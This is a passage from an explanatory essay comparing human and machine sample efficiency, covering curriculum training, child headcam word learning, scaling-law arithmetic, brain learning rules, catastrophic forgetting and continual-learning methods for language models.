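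Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *CurLL*, tested the effect of order more directly. They drew more than 1,300 skills from an American framework for early learning and the Cambridge primary curriculum, and divided them into five stages, the first for children up to the age of five and the others covering a year each. A language model wrote stories, questions and instructions to teach each skill, with vocabulary suited to the age. The researchers trained a small model of 135 million weights on the same text in two ways, once with the stages shuffled together and once stage by stage.

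The model taught in order did better on the most advanced stage it had reached and worse on the earlier ones. It forgot most in areas that later lessons rarely build on, such as physical development in the first stage and digital literacy in the second. Kalyan and colleagues credit the progressive order for the better results on later stages. A simpler explanation is that a network does best on whatever it saw last. They did not try the stages in another order, so the experiment cannot rule this out.

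CurLL also follows the stages of a child's development, but uses far more language than a child hears. Its five stages contain 23.4 billion tokens, including 2.12 billion in the first. A five-year-old has heard perhaps 10 to 35 million words, so even the first stage contains at least 60 tokens for every word the child has heard. The results are evidence about forgetting, but they provide little evidence about whether a sensible order reduces the amount of data a machine needs.

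### One child's view

Video from cameras worn by children is closer to what a child really experiences. The SAYCam collection contains about 500 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months, who wore a camera on their heads for an hour or two a week. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used only the images. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University reported in *Science* that they had used the images together with the words spoken in the recordings.

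A model called CVCL learned from 61 hours of one child's video, together with transcripts of what people said to him. Whenever somebody spoke, training moved the model's representations of the picture and the words closer together, and moved those of mismatched pairs apart. If people often said "ball" while a ball was in view, the model gradually came to associate the two. It was then tested by being given a written word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The model was right about 62 per cent of the time on images from the child's own recordings, and about 35 per cent of the time on clean photographs of objects it had not seen before.

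Sixty-one hours is about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours in that period. For a method with no built-in knowledge of objects or people's intentions, 62 per cent is a good result, and it weakens the claim that machines always need vastly more data than children. The 35 per cent is less encouraging, because a toddler who knows the word "ball" can usually recognise an unfamiliar one in a shop.

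Three later papers address different doubts about the result. One doubt was that this child might be unusual. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much usable data, and found similar learning with data from each of the three children and with several network designs.

Another difficulty is that parents often name things that are out of view or hard to pick out in a cluttered room. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) gave the model a bias towards treating a scene as a set of separate objects. Its accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than CVCL's on a similar test. That is a small gain from one of the ingredients that Lake and colleagues considered essential to human learning, though testing one version of the idea is not enough to show how much it can help.

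The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers raised the more basic objection that such models train on stored recordings, while a child lives through events once and in order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses this with a model that trains on the video once, from beginning to end, and still learns to connect words with the things they name.

All these models get help that no child gets, because they learn from transcripts that already divide speech into words. Babies have to find the words in a stream of sound. The tests mostly cover names for visible things, so they don't measure how well the models learn words such as "tomorrow" or "because".

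### What a recording leaves out

The child wearing the camera could point at the cat, say "dog" and be corrected, and his parents adjusted what they said to what he seemed to understand. A model trained on the recording receives the results of these exchanges but cannot start one. Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in CurLL, and write that truly human-like learning would need an interactive environment instead of a fixed dataset.

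BabyLM added an interaction track in 2025 to test this. In the organisers' example, a small model is given the beginning of a passage and continues it. A larger model corrects the continuation, and the small one is trained on the correction and trained to favour it over its own attempt. The resulting model scored 54.1 on the language tasks, compared with 55.4 for the same network after ordinary training on text. The winning team had a teacher model mark the small model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and reached 54.4. Both interactive models did somewhat better than the ordinary one on measures of human-likeness, such as whether the same words are difficult for the model and for human readers.

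Adding pictures has been no more successful. Choshen and colleagues report that no competition entry trained on images and text has beaten the organisers' baselines. The organisers have now merged both tracks into the main ones, partly because there were too few entrants. A model in one paper at the 2025 workshop did beat the picture baselines, and the paper argued that the image data supplied by the organisers was limiting entrants' results.

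These results give little support to the idea that interaction explains why children need so little data. But correcting the end of a paragraph is very different from bringing up a child, because the teacher and the pupil don't share a room, toys or a purpose, and the pupil makes no requests.

### The learner driver

Outside language, the most common comparison is with driving. Patel writes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo and Tesla have needed enormous amounts of data. Even counting the teenager's roughly 16 years of physical experience, he says, the gap is at least a thousand-fold to ten-thousand-fold.

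We can check this against published mileage. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, which is a guess, that is roughly 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. Dividing by 20 hours of lessons gives ratios of about 330,000 and 17 million. Dividing by the teenager's roughly 93,000 waking hours since birth gives about 70 and 3,600. If mileage is the right measure, Patel's claim therefore holds for Tesla but not for Waymo.

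The number of miles Waymo's cars have driven is probably not a good measure of how much data a machine needs to learn to drive. Every robotaxi trip adds to the total whether or not engineers train on the recording, and most miles are uneventful. But the total also leaves out the billions of simulated miles Waymo uses for training. The software must also meet a higher standard than a new driver. Newly licensed teenagers crash more often than experienced drivers, and a company that puts nobody at the wheel cannot accept a beginner's crash record. The software must also fit on a computer in the car, which limits the size of the network.

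Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's data is unfair. He proposes a better test, which would give an existing general learning method the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in games, videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a real car. He is confident that no current method would produce a competent driver, because companies would otherwise have chosen this much easier route. The essay is more tentative, and puts the chance at about 60 per cent that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla, and nobody has built it.

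## Why do people need less data?

A larger network is only one possible reason why people learn from so little data. They may also know more before they start, inherit more from evolution, or have a better way of adjusting the connections in their brains. Several of these could be true together, so it matters how much of the gap each can explain. Recent models learn from at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a person does.

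### A game without familiar cues

Lake and colleagues defended their Frostbite comparison by saying that people never start from scratch. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this prior knowledge helps in one game. The player crosses platforms and ladders to pick up a key and reach a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Nobody told the players the goal, but on average they finished in 1.8 minutes and died 3.3 times.

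The researchers then redrew the game's pictures so that they no longer showed what things were, but kept the layout, the rules and the shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

| What the player saw | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream in place of dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
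| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All the cues about objects masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. People playing the original evidently used the pictures to work out what to do.

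The most general knowledge helped players most. They lost more time when they could not tell which things were objects than when they could see the objects but could not identify them. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways raised the time to only about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

The 20-minute figure is probably too low, because the time limit was 30 minutes and many people gave up on that version, even after the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game.

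Dubey and colleagues compared people with a machine on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for reinforcement learning. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions with the familiar pictures and about 6,500 without them. The machine took about 4 million either way. Masking the pictures roughly doubled the number of actions people needed, but they still needed about 600 times fewer than the machine.

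The remaining factor of 600 could come from a better way of learning, or from knowledge that players could still use despite the new pictures. They still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left and that a game has a goal. The researchers also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody can remove everything an adult knows, so the experiment cannot show how well a person with no prior knowledge would play.

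The opposite approach is to give the knowledge to a machine. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described a program that started with general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals, and learned a range of Atari-style games about as quickly as people. Together, the two experiments make it likely that much of the human advantage in such games comes from knowledge. But people had coded the program's knowledge by hand, as with Bayesian Program Learning.

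Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game from the 2018 study, a robot shared the screen with a princess, and the empty space around them contained hidden rewards. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Unlike the machine in these games, a pretrained language model already knows a great deal. If prior knowledge explains most of the gap, the model should learn new things quickly, and in its context window it often does. For example, it can use unfamiliar software after reading the documentation once. But Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers still need a great deal of data to train each additional skill into the weights. Prior knowledge is therefore a good explanation of why a model can apply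 a rule after being told it once, but it doesn't explain well why changing the weights takes so many examples. Perhaps text supplies the wrong kind of knowledge for efficient training, but anyone proposing this would have to say what the right kind is.

### What the genome can hold

Players learn some of what they know during childhood, but they have part of it very early in infancy. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a primitive notion of objects at two months, start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The order in which infants acquire this knowledge roughly matches its importance in the game. Two months leaves little time for learning, which suggests that evolution supplied at least the beginnings of this knowledge.

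Some people say that evolution did our pretraining, so a fair comparison would count all our ancestors' experience as human training data. Patel replies that the result of that pretraining would not fit in the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes. The genome actually holds about 0.75 gigabytes. It has about 3 billion letters, and each takes two bits because DNA uses only four different letters. At one byte each, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's largest model would take up 1.6 terabytes, or about 2,000 times as much. Patel adds that only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, though the useful part is larger because some of the rest controls when and where genes are active.

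The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in 2019. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take some 3,700 trillion bits. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, around 600,000 times too few. The small worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome has ample room to list every connection.

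Patel concludes from this kind of arithmetic that the equivalent of training the weights must happen within a lifetime, while Zador concludes that human genes must contain rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. A single rule, such as one that connects cells of one type to nearby cells of another, can arrange millions of neurons. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. In his view, animals learn quickly because so much useful structure is already in place, and training an artificial network corresponds partly to evolution.

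This view is compatible with the small size of the genome, because a very short rule can save a lot of learning. For example, the machine that played the small game used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter to every part of a picture. That design takes only a few lines of code, and it builds in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. When the researchers made similar things look different, the machine needed nearly twice as many actions. None of the other changes to the pictures slowed it significantly.

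Language models can also benefit from training on abstract patterns before they see text. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a model on about 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns, each generated by a simple random rule, and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Although the patterns contained no words or facts, the model learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch, and the patterns were better preparation than ten times as much web text. This supports the idea that a learner can inherit something useful without inheriting knowledge of the world. The gain is tiny compared with the human advantage, though evolution had much longer to find good preparation.

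Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and good measures of error, known as loss functions. He mentions that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the loss functions more important. In pretraining, a language model is trained only to predict the next token. A brain may have many inborn rewards, including food, relief from pain, social approval and satisfied curiosity, which direct learning towards what matters to the animal. A baby who enjoys looking at faces, for example, will collect a lot of data about faces without anybody choosing it for her. The genes could encode such a reward with little information, because they need only specify roughly what a face looks like and that seeing one is pleasant.

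Researchers have tried giving machines one such reward, for curiosity. In the small game, the machine got a reward only at the end, and a standard reinforcement learning method was not close to finishing after 10 million steps. Dubey and colleagues had to use a method that added a reward for curiosity, which finished in 4 million. The right reward can therefore determine whether a machine learns a task at all. But even with this reward, the machine was hundreds of times slower than people. Byrnes, who has written at length about the brain's inborn rewards, also seems to doubt that they explain most of the difference.

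### Would a much larger model need less data?

The brain's 100 trillion connections, or synapses, are about 60 times as many as the weights in DeepSeek's largest model. This matters because larger models learn more from each token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from DeepMind, estimates how much more, using the results of over 400 training runs. Its formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model that the same researchers built:

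L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of error in next-token prediction. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra error from limited training data. A, B, a and b are constants chosen to fit the results.

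Suppose someone could add unlimited weights to a model and wanted to reach the same loss with as little data as possible. We can work out how much data this would save in four steps.

1. Let r be the size term divided by the data term. The two terms together are then (1 + r) × B/D^b.
2. With unlimited weights, the size term shrinks to zero, and only the data term is left.
3. The loss stays the same if the new data term equals the two old terms together. If the smaller dataset has D′ tokens, then B/D′^b = (1 + r) × B/D^b.
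4. Rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + r)^(1/b), which is the factor by which the data can shrink.

The value of *r* depends on how the developer balanced size and data. A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss possible for its computing budget. The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer can make the model 1 per cent larger and the dataset 1 per cent smaller for about the same money. That lowers the size term by about *a* per cent and raises the data term by about *b* per cent. These changes cancel out at the best balance, which happens when *r* = *b*/*a*.

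The published constants are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so r is about 0.82 and the data can shrink by a factor of about 8.5. This is the calculation behind Patel's statement that even infinitely many weights would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten.

The original constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers later confirmed, and that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. With the new constants, the factor is 7.1.

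A later criticism is that the formula adds the two terms, so the benefit of extra weights never depends on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested this at Meta on two large sets of models (*Skaling*, 2026). The formula's errors were largest, at several per cent, when a model had very many or very few weights for its amount of data. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the two terms to a power before adding E. The four steps above still work for this version, with different constants, because the loss stays the same whenever the sum inside the brackets does.

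| Source of the constants | a | b | Saving from a compute-optimal start | Saving if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original law | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times | about 140 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7.1 times | 44 times |
| Videau and colleagues, existing set of models | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times | 35 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own models | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times | 9 times |

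Patel's factor of ten is therefore about right, or somewhat too high, for a compute-optimal model. It is too low for a small model trained on a lot of data, where most of the avoidable error comes from the model's size and r is high. Developers often build such models because they are cheap to run, and the network in a self-driving car also has to be small. For example, the smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its r is about 5.5, and an infinitely large model would need about 170 times less data.

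This saving reduces 15 trillion tokens to 90 billion, which is still over 300 times Patel's figure for the amount of language in a childhood. The saving is large mainly because the small model used its data so inefficiently.

### Does the law apply to brains?

With the refitted constants, the law predicts that an infinitely large model trained on only 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.7, which is equivalent to giving the right token a 2.4 per cent chance. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, it predicts a loss of about 1.97, or 14 per cent. If a brain obeyed the same law, no number of synapses would make up for the small number of words a person encounters in childhood.

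There is good reason to doubt the law this far outside the original runs, which used models of up to about 16 billion weights and at least 5 billion tokens. The brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest of these models had weights, and 200 million tokens is one twenty-fifth of the smallest dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the law's rule for balancing size and data, but a brain is far from that balance. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the law's predictions of loss also get worse as the jump in computing power grows.

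The law already fails for some models trained on very little data. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were strangely high, up to 70 per cent above those of models trained with similar amounts of computing. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and nobody knows why they did so badly. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens would have 0.000002 tokens per synapse. These failures don't support the idea that size makes up for a lack of data, at least with the training method of the time.

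But training methods can change. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) asks how best to use 200 million tokens, roughly Patel's figure for a childhood, when computing power is unlimited. Its method combines repeated passes through the text, larger models, stronger limits on overfitting and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained models. This does as well as the ordinary method would with 5.17 times as much data. When the researchers continued training a model on mathematical text, the usual approach needed 17.5 times as much data as their methods did. That is some evidence against Patel's point about additional skills, because it suggests that developers use more data for those skills than they need to.

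The comparison with people also assumes that equal loss means equal ability. Gwern Branwen's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) points out that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already seems to predict the next token better than people do. Yet GPT-2 could not do a person's job. If people are worse at predicting text but better at most other things, we cannot use a law about predicting text to determine how much data their abilities require.

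A synapse may not be equivalent to a weight either. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. Byrnes thinks much of that detail is irrelevant to what the neuron does, just as much of a transistor's complicated physics is irrelevant to how it works as a switch.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains work in a regime that AI developers have hardly explored, with far more connections than the data seem to justify and very large changes at each learning step. Such a learner would do badly for a long time, memorise little and eventually generalise well. The essay suggests testing this by training models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps. It calls the idea "unlikely" and presents it only as a proposal.

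### How might the brain correct its errors?

Backpropagation works well on a computer, but many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do it. We can see why in a network with two weights. The network multiplies an input of 1 by the first weight, 2, to get the value of a middle unit, then multiplies that value by the second weight, 3, to get an output of 6. The right answer is 9. As in the taxi example, the error is the square of the difference.

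- For the second weight, the slope is 2 × (6 − 9) × 2 = −12. The last 2 is the value of the middle unit.
- For the first weight, the slope is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 × 1 = −18. The 3 is the second weight, and the 1 is the input.

Correcting the first weight therefore requires the value of the second, which is further along the path. A computer can look it up. A synapse normally passes signals in one direction, so a brain would need a separate return path whose connections always matched the strength of the forward ones. It would also have to keep each neuron's original activity available until the correction arrived, and prevent the correction from disturbing that activity.

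Predictive coding, which Rafal Bogacz and others have developed as a possible account of learning in the brain, doesn't need a separate backward pass. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the activities then shift to reduce the prediction errors. In the example, the output is fixed at the right answer, 9, and the middle unit can change. The first connection predicts that the middle unit will be 2, but the output will be 9 only if the middle unit is 3. The middle unit settles at 2.9, where the sum of the two squared errors is smallest.

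This leaves an error of 0.9 at the middle unit and 0.3 at the output. Each weight now changes in proportion to the error at one end of its connection times the activity at the other. This product is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the first weight and 0.3 × 2.9 = 0.87 for the second. Both weights increase, as they would with backpropagation, though in different proportions. Each change depends only on the error and activity at the two ends of the connection. However, the output error has to be multiplied by 3 on its way to the middle unit, so the standard version still needs a return path that matches the forward one. Settling also takes many small steps for every example.

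Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, uses connections that work in both directions. The network first settles with only the input fixed. A small push then moves the output towards the right answer, and the network settles again. A connection gets stronger if its two ends are more active together after the push, and weaker if they are less active together. For a very small push, these changes follow the true slope of the error. The method therefore needs no separate circuit for errors, but it needs two rounds of settling and connections that are equally strong in both directions.

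Neither method has replaced backpropagation in large models. Predictive coding long worked poorly in networks with many layers. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues reliably trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple classification tasks. The large language models documented in 2025 and 2026, such as Olmo 3, DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon, still learn by backpropagation. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* concludes that no proposed rule for learning in the brain, from the first in 1949 onward, has done better than backpropagation, and that most have done worse. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation and suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 might have a better learning algorithm than people.

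These methods learn more slowly on today's chips, but that comparison is unfair because they were designed for neurons, which work in parallel and use little energy. They mostly aim to find the same weight changes as backpropagation, or similar ones, in a way a brain could. If they succeed, they will explain how a brain could learn, but there is no obvious reason why it should then need thousands of times less data. The best evidence to the contrary comes from Yuhang Song and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that, in small networks, letting the activities settle before changing the weights reduced interference between new and old learning and helped when data were limited.

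### Is a major algorithm missing?

Patel concludes from the Chinchilla calculation that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". Byrnes also thinks an important algorithm is missing. His main argument, which does not depend on the scaling law, is that no existing general method could learn to drive from a teenager's amount of experience. He adds that people keep learning, plan with a learned model of the world, and, unlike a language model in pretraining, do not learn by pure imitation. The circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Byrnes thinks it is coherent but wrong to picture the brain as an extremely large language model.

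The opposing view is that known factors are enough to explain the difference. People start each task with years of knowledge and inherited abilities, and their brains are very large. Developers have had little reason to save data, because new text has usually been cheaper than extra computing power. When they do try, they find savings. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as having that much more new text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training text, then added the new documents to that text. This gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

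Byrnes objects to counting such savings. A program that learns chess by playing 40 million games against itself has still had all that practice, even if it could have learned the rules from a hundred real games. People usually take in little else while they replay a memory or imagine a game, and a childhood has a limited number of hours. So techniques that go over the same material hundreds of times help engineers who have little data, but they do not explain how people learn from so little. Some researchers reply that the brain may run many fast simulations without our noticing. Byrnes finds this implausible, and no one has measured how much of this kind of practice a person gets.

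The savings measured so far do not account for the whole gap. Starting from a compute-optimal model, unlimited model size would reduce the data needed by a factor of three to nine. Better use of a small dataset reduces it by a factor of about five, but part of that saving comes from larger models. In Dubey's game, prior knowledge reduced playing time by at least a factor of eleven, but this factor cannot meaningfully be multiplied by the others because they measure words. The known factors together might still be enough to explain the gap, but no experiment has shown this.

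People who think known factors suffice still expect to need better ways of learning after release and planning with a world model, so their disagreement with those who think an algorithm is missing is partly about words. The two sides disagree more clearly about how much computing power is needed. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch. His opponents expect it to take at least a thousand times as much, because most ways of learning more from each example also involve more calculation. Lee's grid patterns are an exception, since they saved both data and computing power, but only by a modest amount.

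## Can a model go on learning after it is released?

Both sides of the debate over whether AI is missing an algorithm think machines will need a better way to learn after release. Developers can already train a finished model further, but doing so can damage what it learned before.

### How new training erases old skills

A model with two weights is enough to show the damage. It multiplies one input by w1 and another by w2, and adds the results. As in the taxi example, the error is the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

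1. Task A asks for an output of 1 when the inputs are (1, 1). The model's first output is 0. The slope of the error is 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2 for each weight, so both rise to 0.2.
2. The output is now 0.4 and the slope is −1.2, so both weights rise to 0.32. Further updates take them to 0.5 each, which gives the right output for A.
3. Training switches to task B, which asks for an output of 0 when the inputs are (1, 0). The model outputs 0.5. The slope is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 for w1 and 2 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 for w2, so w1 falls to 0.4 and w2 stays where it is.
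4. Further updates bring w1 down to 0. The model now gets B right, but with weights of (0, 0.5) its output for A has halved.

Weights of (0, 1) would solve both tasks, so the model had enough capacity. Training on B did not find them because it reduced only the error on B. If a developer mixes the two tasks, each example of A raises both weights and each example of B lowers only w1, so w2 keeps rising until the model reaches (0, 1).

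Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, catastrophic forgetting, in very small networks in 1989. According to Transformer, large language models are just as prone to it, and there is some evidence that larger ones forget more. The damage depends on how much the tasks share weights. If task A had used only the second input and task B only the first, neither would have changed the other's weight.

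### A fast memory and a slow one

People forget too, but usually gradually. Someone who starts learning Italian does not lose her French within a week. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation called complementary learning systems, in which two parts of the brain share the work of learning.

The hippocampus, deep in the brain, records new events quickly. It uses largely separate groups of neurons for different events, so a new memory does little harm to the old ones. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and keeps its knowledge in shared connections, much as an artificial network does. The hippocampus replays recent memories to the neocortex, which absorbs them a little at a time among everything else it is learning. This has the same effect as mixing tasks A and B.

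Storing memories separately protects them but does not connect them. A clerk who remembered every supplier contract individually might never notice that most of them expire in the autumn. Shared connections make such generalisation possible because one lesson can change the answers to many questions, which is also why they cause forgetting.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages in this transfer. Soon after learning, even while a person is awake, the brain stabilises a fragile new memory. Later, during sleep, the hippocampus replays the memory in step with the slow rhythms of the cortex, and this replay strengthens and reorganises it. The paper compares a released language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories.

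The comparison works better for facts than for skills. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with this condition, had surgery in 1953 that removed most of his hippocampus on both sides. Over several days, he still got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. Other parts of his brain evidently went on changing, whereas a released model's weights do not.

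### Rehearsal, protection and lost plasticity

The machine version of replay is to keep some of the old training examples and mix them with the new. It is one of the main workarounds that AI companies use, but the developer needs the old data and has to pay to train on it again. A firm that adapts somebody else's model seldom has that data. To get around this, Huang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the model itself write the examples for rehearsal.

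Rehearsal does not have to be constant. If the two-weight model trains on A again after learning B, its weights become (0.25, 0.75), and another session on B changes them to (0, 0.75). Its output for A is now 0.75 instead of 0.5, and each further round of A and then B halves the remaining error.

Another approach protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation. It estimates how important each weight is to the old task, then adds to the error a penalty for moving the important ones. In the example, both weights are equally important to A. Suppose the penalty for each weight is the square of its distance from 0.5. Training on B then minimizes w1² + (w1 − 0.5)², which gives w1 = 0.25. The model now outputs 0.75 for A instead of 1, and 0.25 for B instead of 0.

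So the penalty halves the forgetting but leaves B half learned. Strengthening the penalty would preserve more of A at the expense of B, and weakening it would do the reverse. No strength gives (0, 1), because w2 would have to rise and training on B does not raise it. A large network usually has more spare weights, and Kirkpatrick's method did help a single network learn several Atari games in turn.

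Low-rank adaptation protects the model's original weights completely, because it trains only the extra weights. Dan Biderman and colleagues summarized their finding in the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. An article in Transformer compares the extra weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported this in *Nature* in 2024, after training networks on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model, although the later tasks were no harder. This happened partly because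 many of the network's units had stopped responding to anything.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least-used units to new random values. The resets keep supplying a little of the random variety that a new network starts with. This preserved plasticity in their experiments, which used much smaller networks than a language model and trained them from scratch. It also conflicts with weight protection, which tries to keep weights from changing.

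### Several speeds of learning in one network

Google researchers have tried to build something between the fast and the slow memory into the network itself. Behrouz and Mirrokni announced the idea in *Introducing Nested Learning* (November 2025) and said it was meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

A transformer has two main kinds of component. Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and the feedforward layers hold much of what the model learned in pretraining. Behrouz and colleagues treat both as memories that update at different rates. Attention responds to every new token but loses everything when the session ends, while the feedforward weights never change after training. They propose a chain of memories between these extremes, each with its own update rate. In an invented example, one block might update its weights every hundred tokens,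 the next every ten thousand and the last every million.

The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have stored, while the slow ones change rarely and so mostly keep what recurs. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it, and the network can recover part of it. Behrouz and colleagues combined this chain with a component that learns its own rule for changing its weights, and called the result Hope. An earlier Google design, Titans, had a small memory that changed its weights in response to surprising input while the main model stayed frozen.

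Hope's developers tested it on learning a new language, adding new categories to a classifier and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. They report promising results but call these designs proofs of concept. Their conclusion is more cautious than the announcement because it treats forgetting as a natural result of compression. A network with a fixed number of weights cannot keep everything it is given, so a good design can only improve the choice of what it loses.

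Hope also imitates only the quick stage of the memory consolidation that inspired it, and omits the later replay, which Behrouz and colleagues consider at least as important. Their comparison with brain waves is loose too. Slow waves of 0.5 to 8 cycles a second do seem to help consolidate memories, but a wave's frequency is the rate at which neurons become active together, not the rate at which their connections change.

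### Could a long context do the job instead?

Some researchers doubt that a model's weights need to change for it to go on learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that simply making systems bigger will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel sets out the case against changing the weights, which he then disputes, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. According to this argument, a model may learn inefficiently in training, but its developer pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, and that keeps improving. Employers often say that a new employee needs six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context window.

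At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of 40-hour weeks come to about 2.1 million words, or 2.8 million tokens, which is less than three times what DeepSeek-V4 accepts. But an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so six months of watching a screen would need more than a billion.

Memory is the first difficulty. A transformer stores a record of every token in its context, which engineers call the KV cache. Patel puts its size at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. At that rate, 2.8 million tokens need about 900 gigabytes, over six times as much as the model's weights, and each user needs a separate cache. Training stores only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token of text, some 35 million times less than the cache uses per token. Newer designs store much less per token in the cache, and Patel doubts that memory is the main obstacle.

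He also objects that a context window keeps the detail of what a model learns, whereas people keep a general point and lose most of the detail, which he thinks helps them generalise. Another of his objections is that the lessons disappear when the session ends. Patel estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of an AI company's computing power goes on serving users. None of that work improves the model, even though the mistakes it makes in real firms show up only in use.

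Notes in external memory survive the session, but Patel compares relying on them to a music school where each student tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and hands the page to the next beginner. The comparison is fair for skills that are hard to put into words, but less so for the filing rule, which fits in one sentence. Much of what a new employee has to learn is similarly easy to write down.

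If the lessons have to go into the weights, the problem of sample efficiency returns. A single user's sessions contain little data, and gradient descent normally needs a lot. One proposed solution is on-policy self-distillation, which uses two copies of the same model, one with the whole session in its context and one without. The copy without the session attempts a task, and at each token, training moves its probabilities towards those of the other copy. Nobody has to grade the result, and every token provides some information, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may have only one score for a whole attempt. The method can pass on only what the model learned in context, so it depends on in-context learning.

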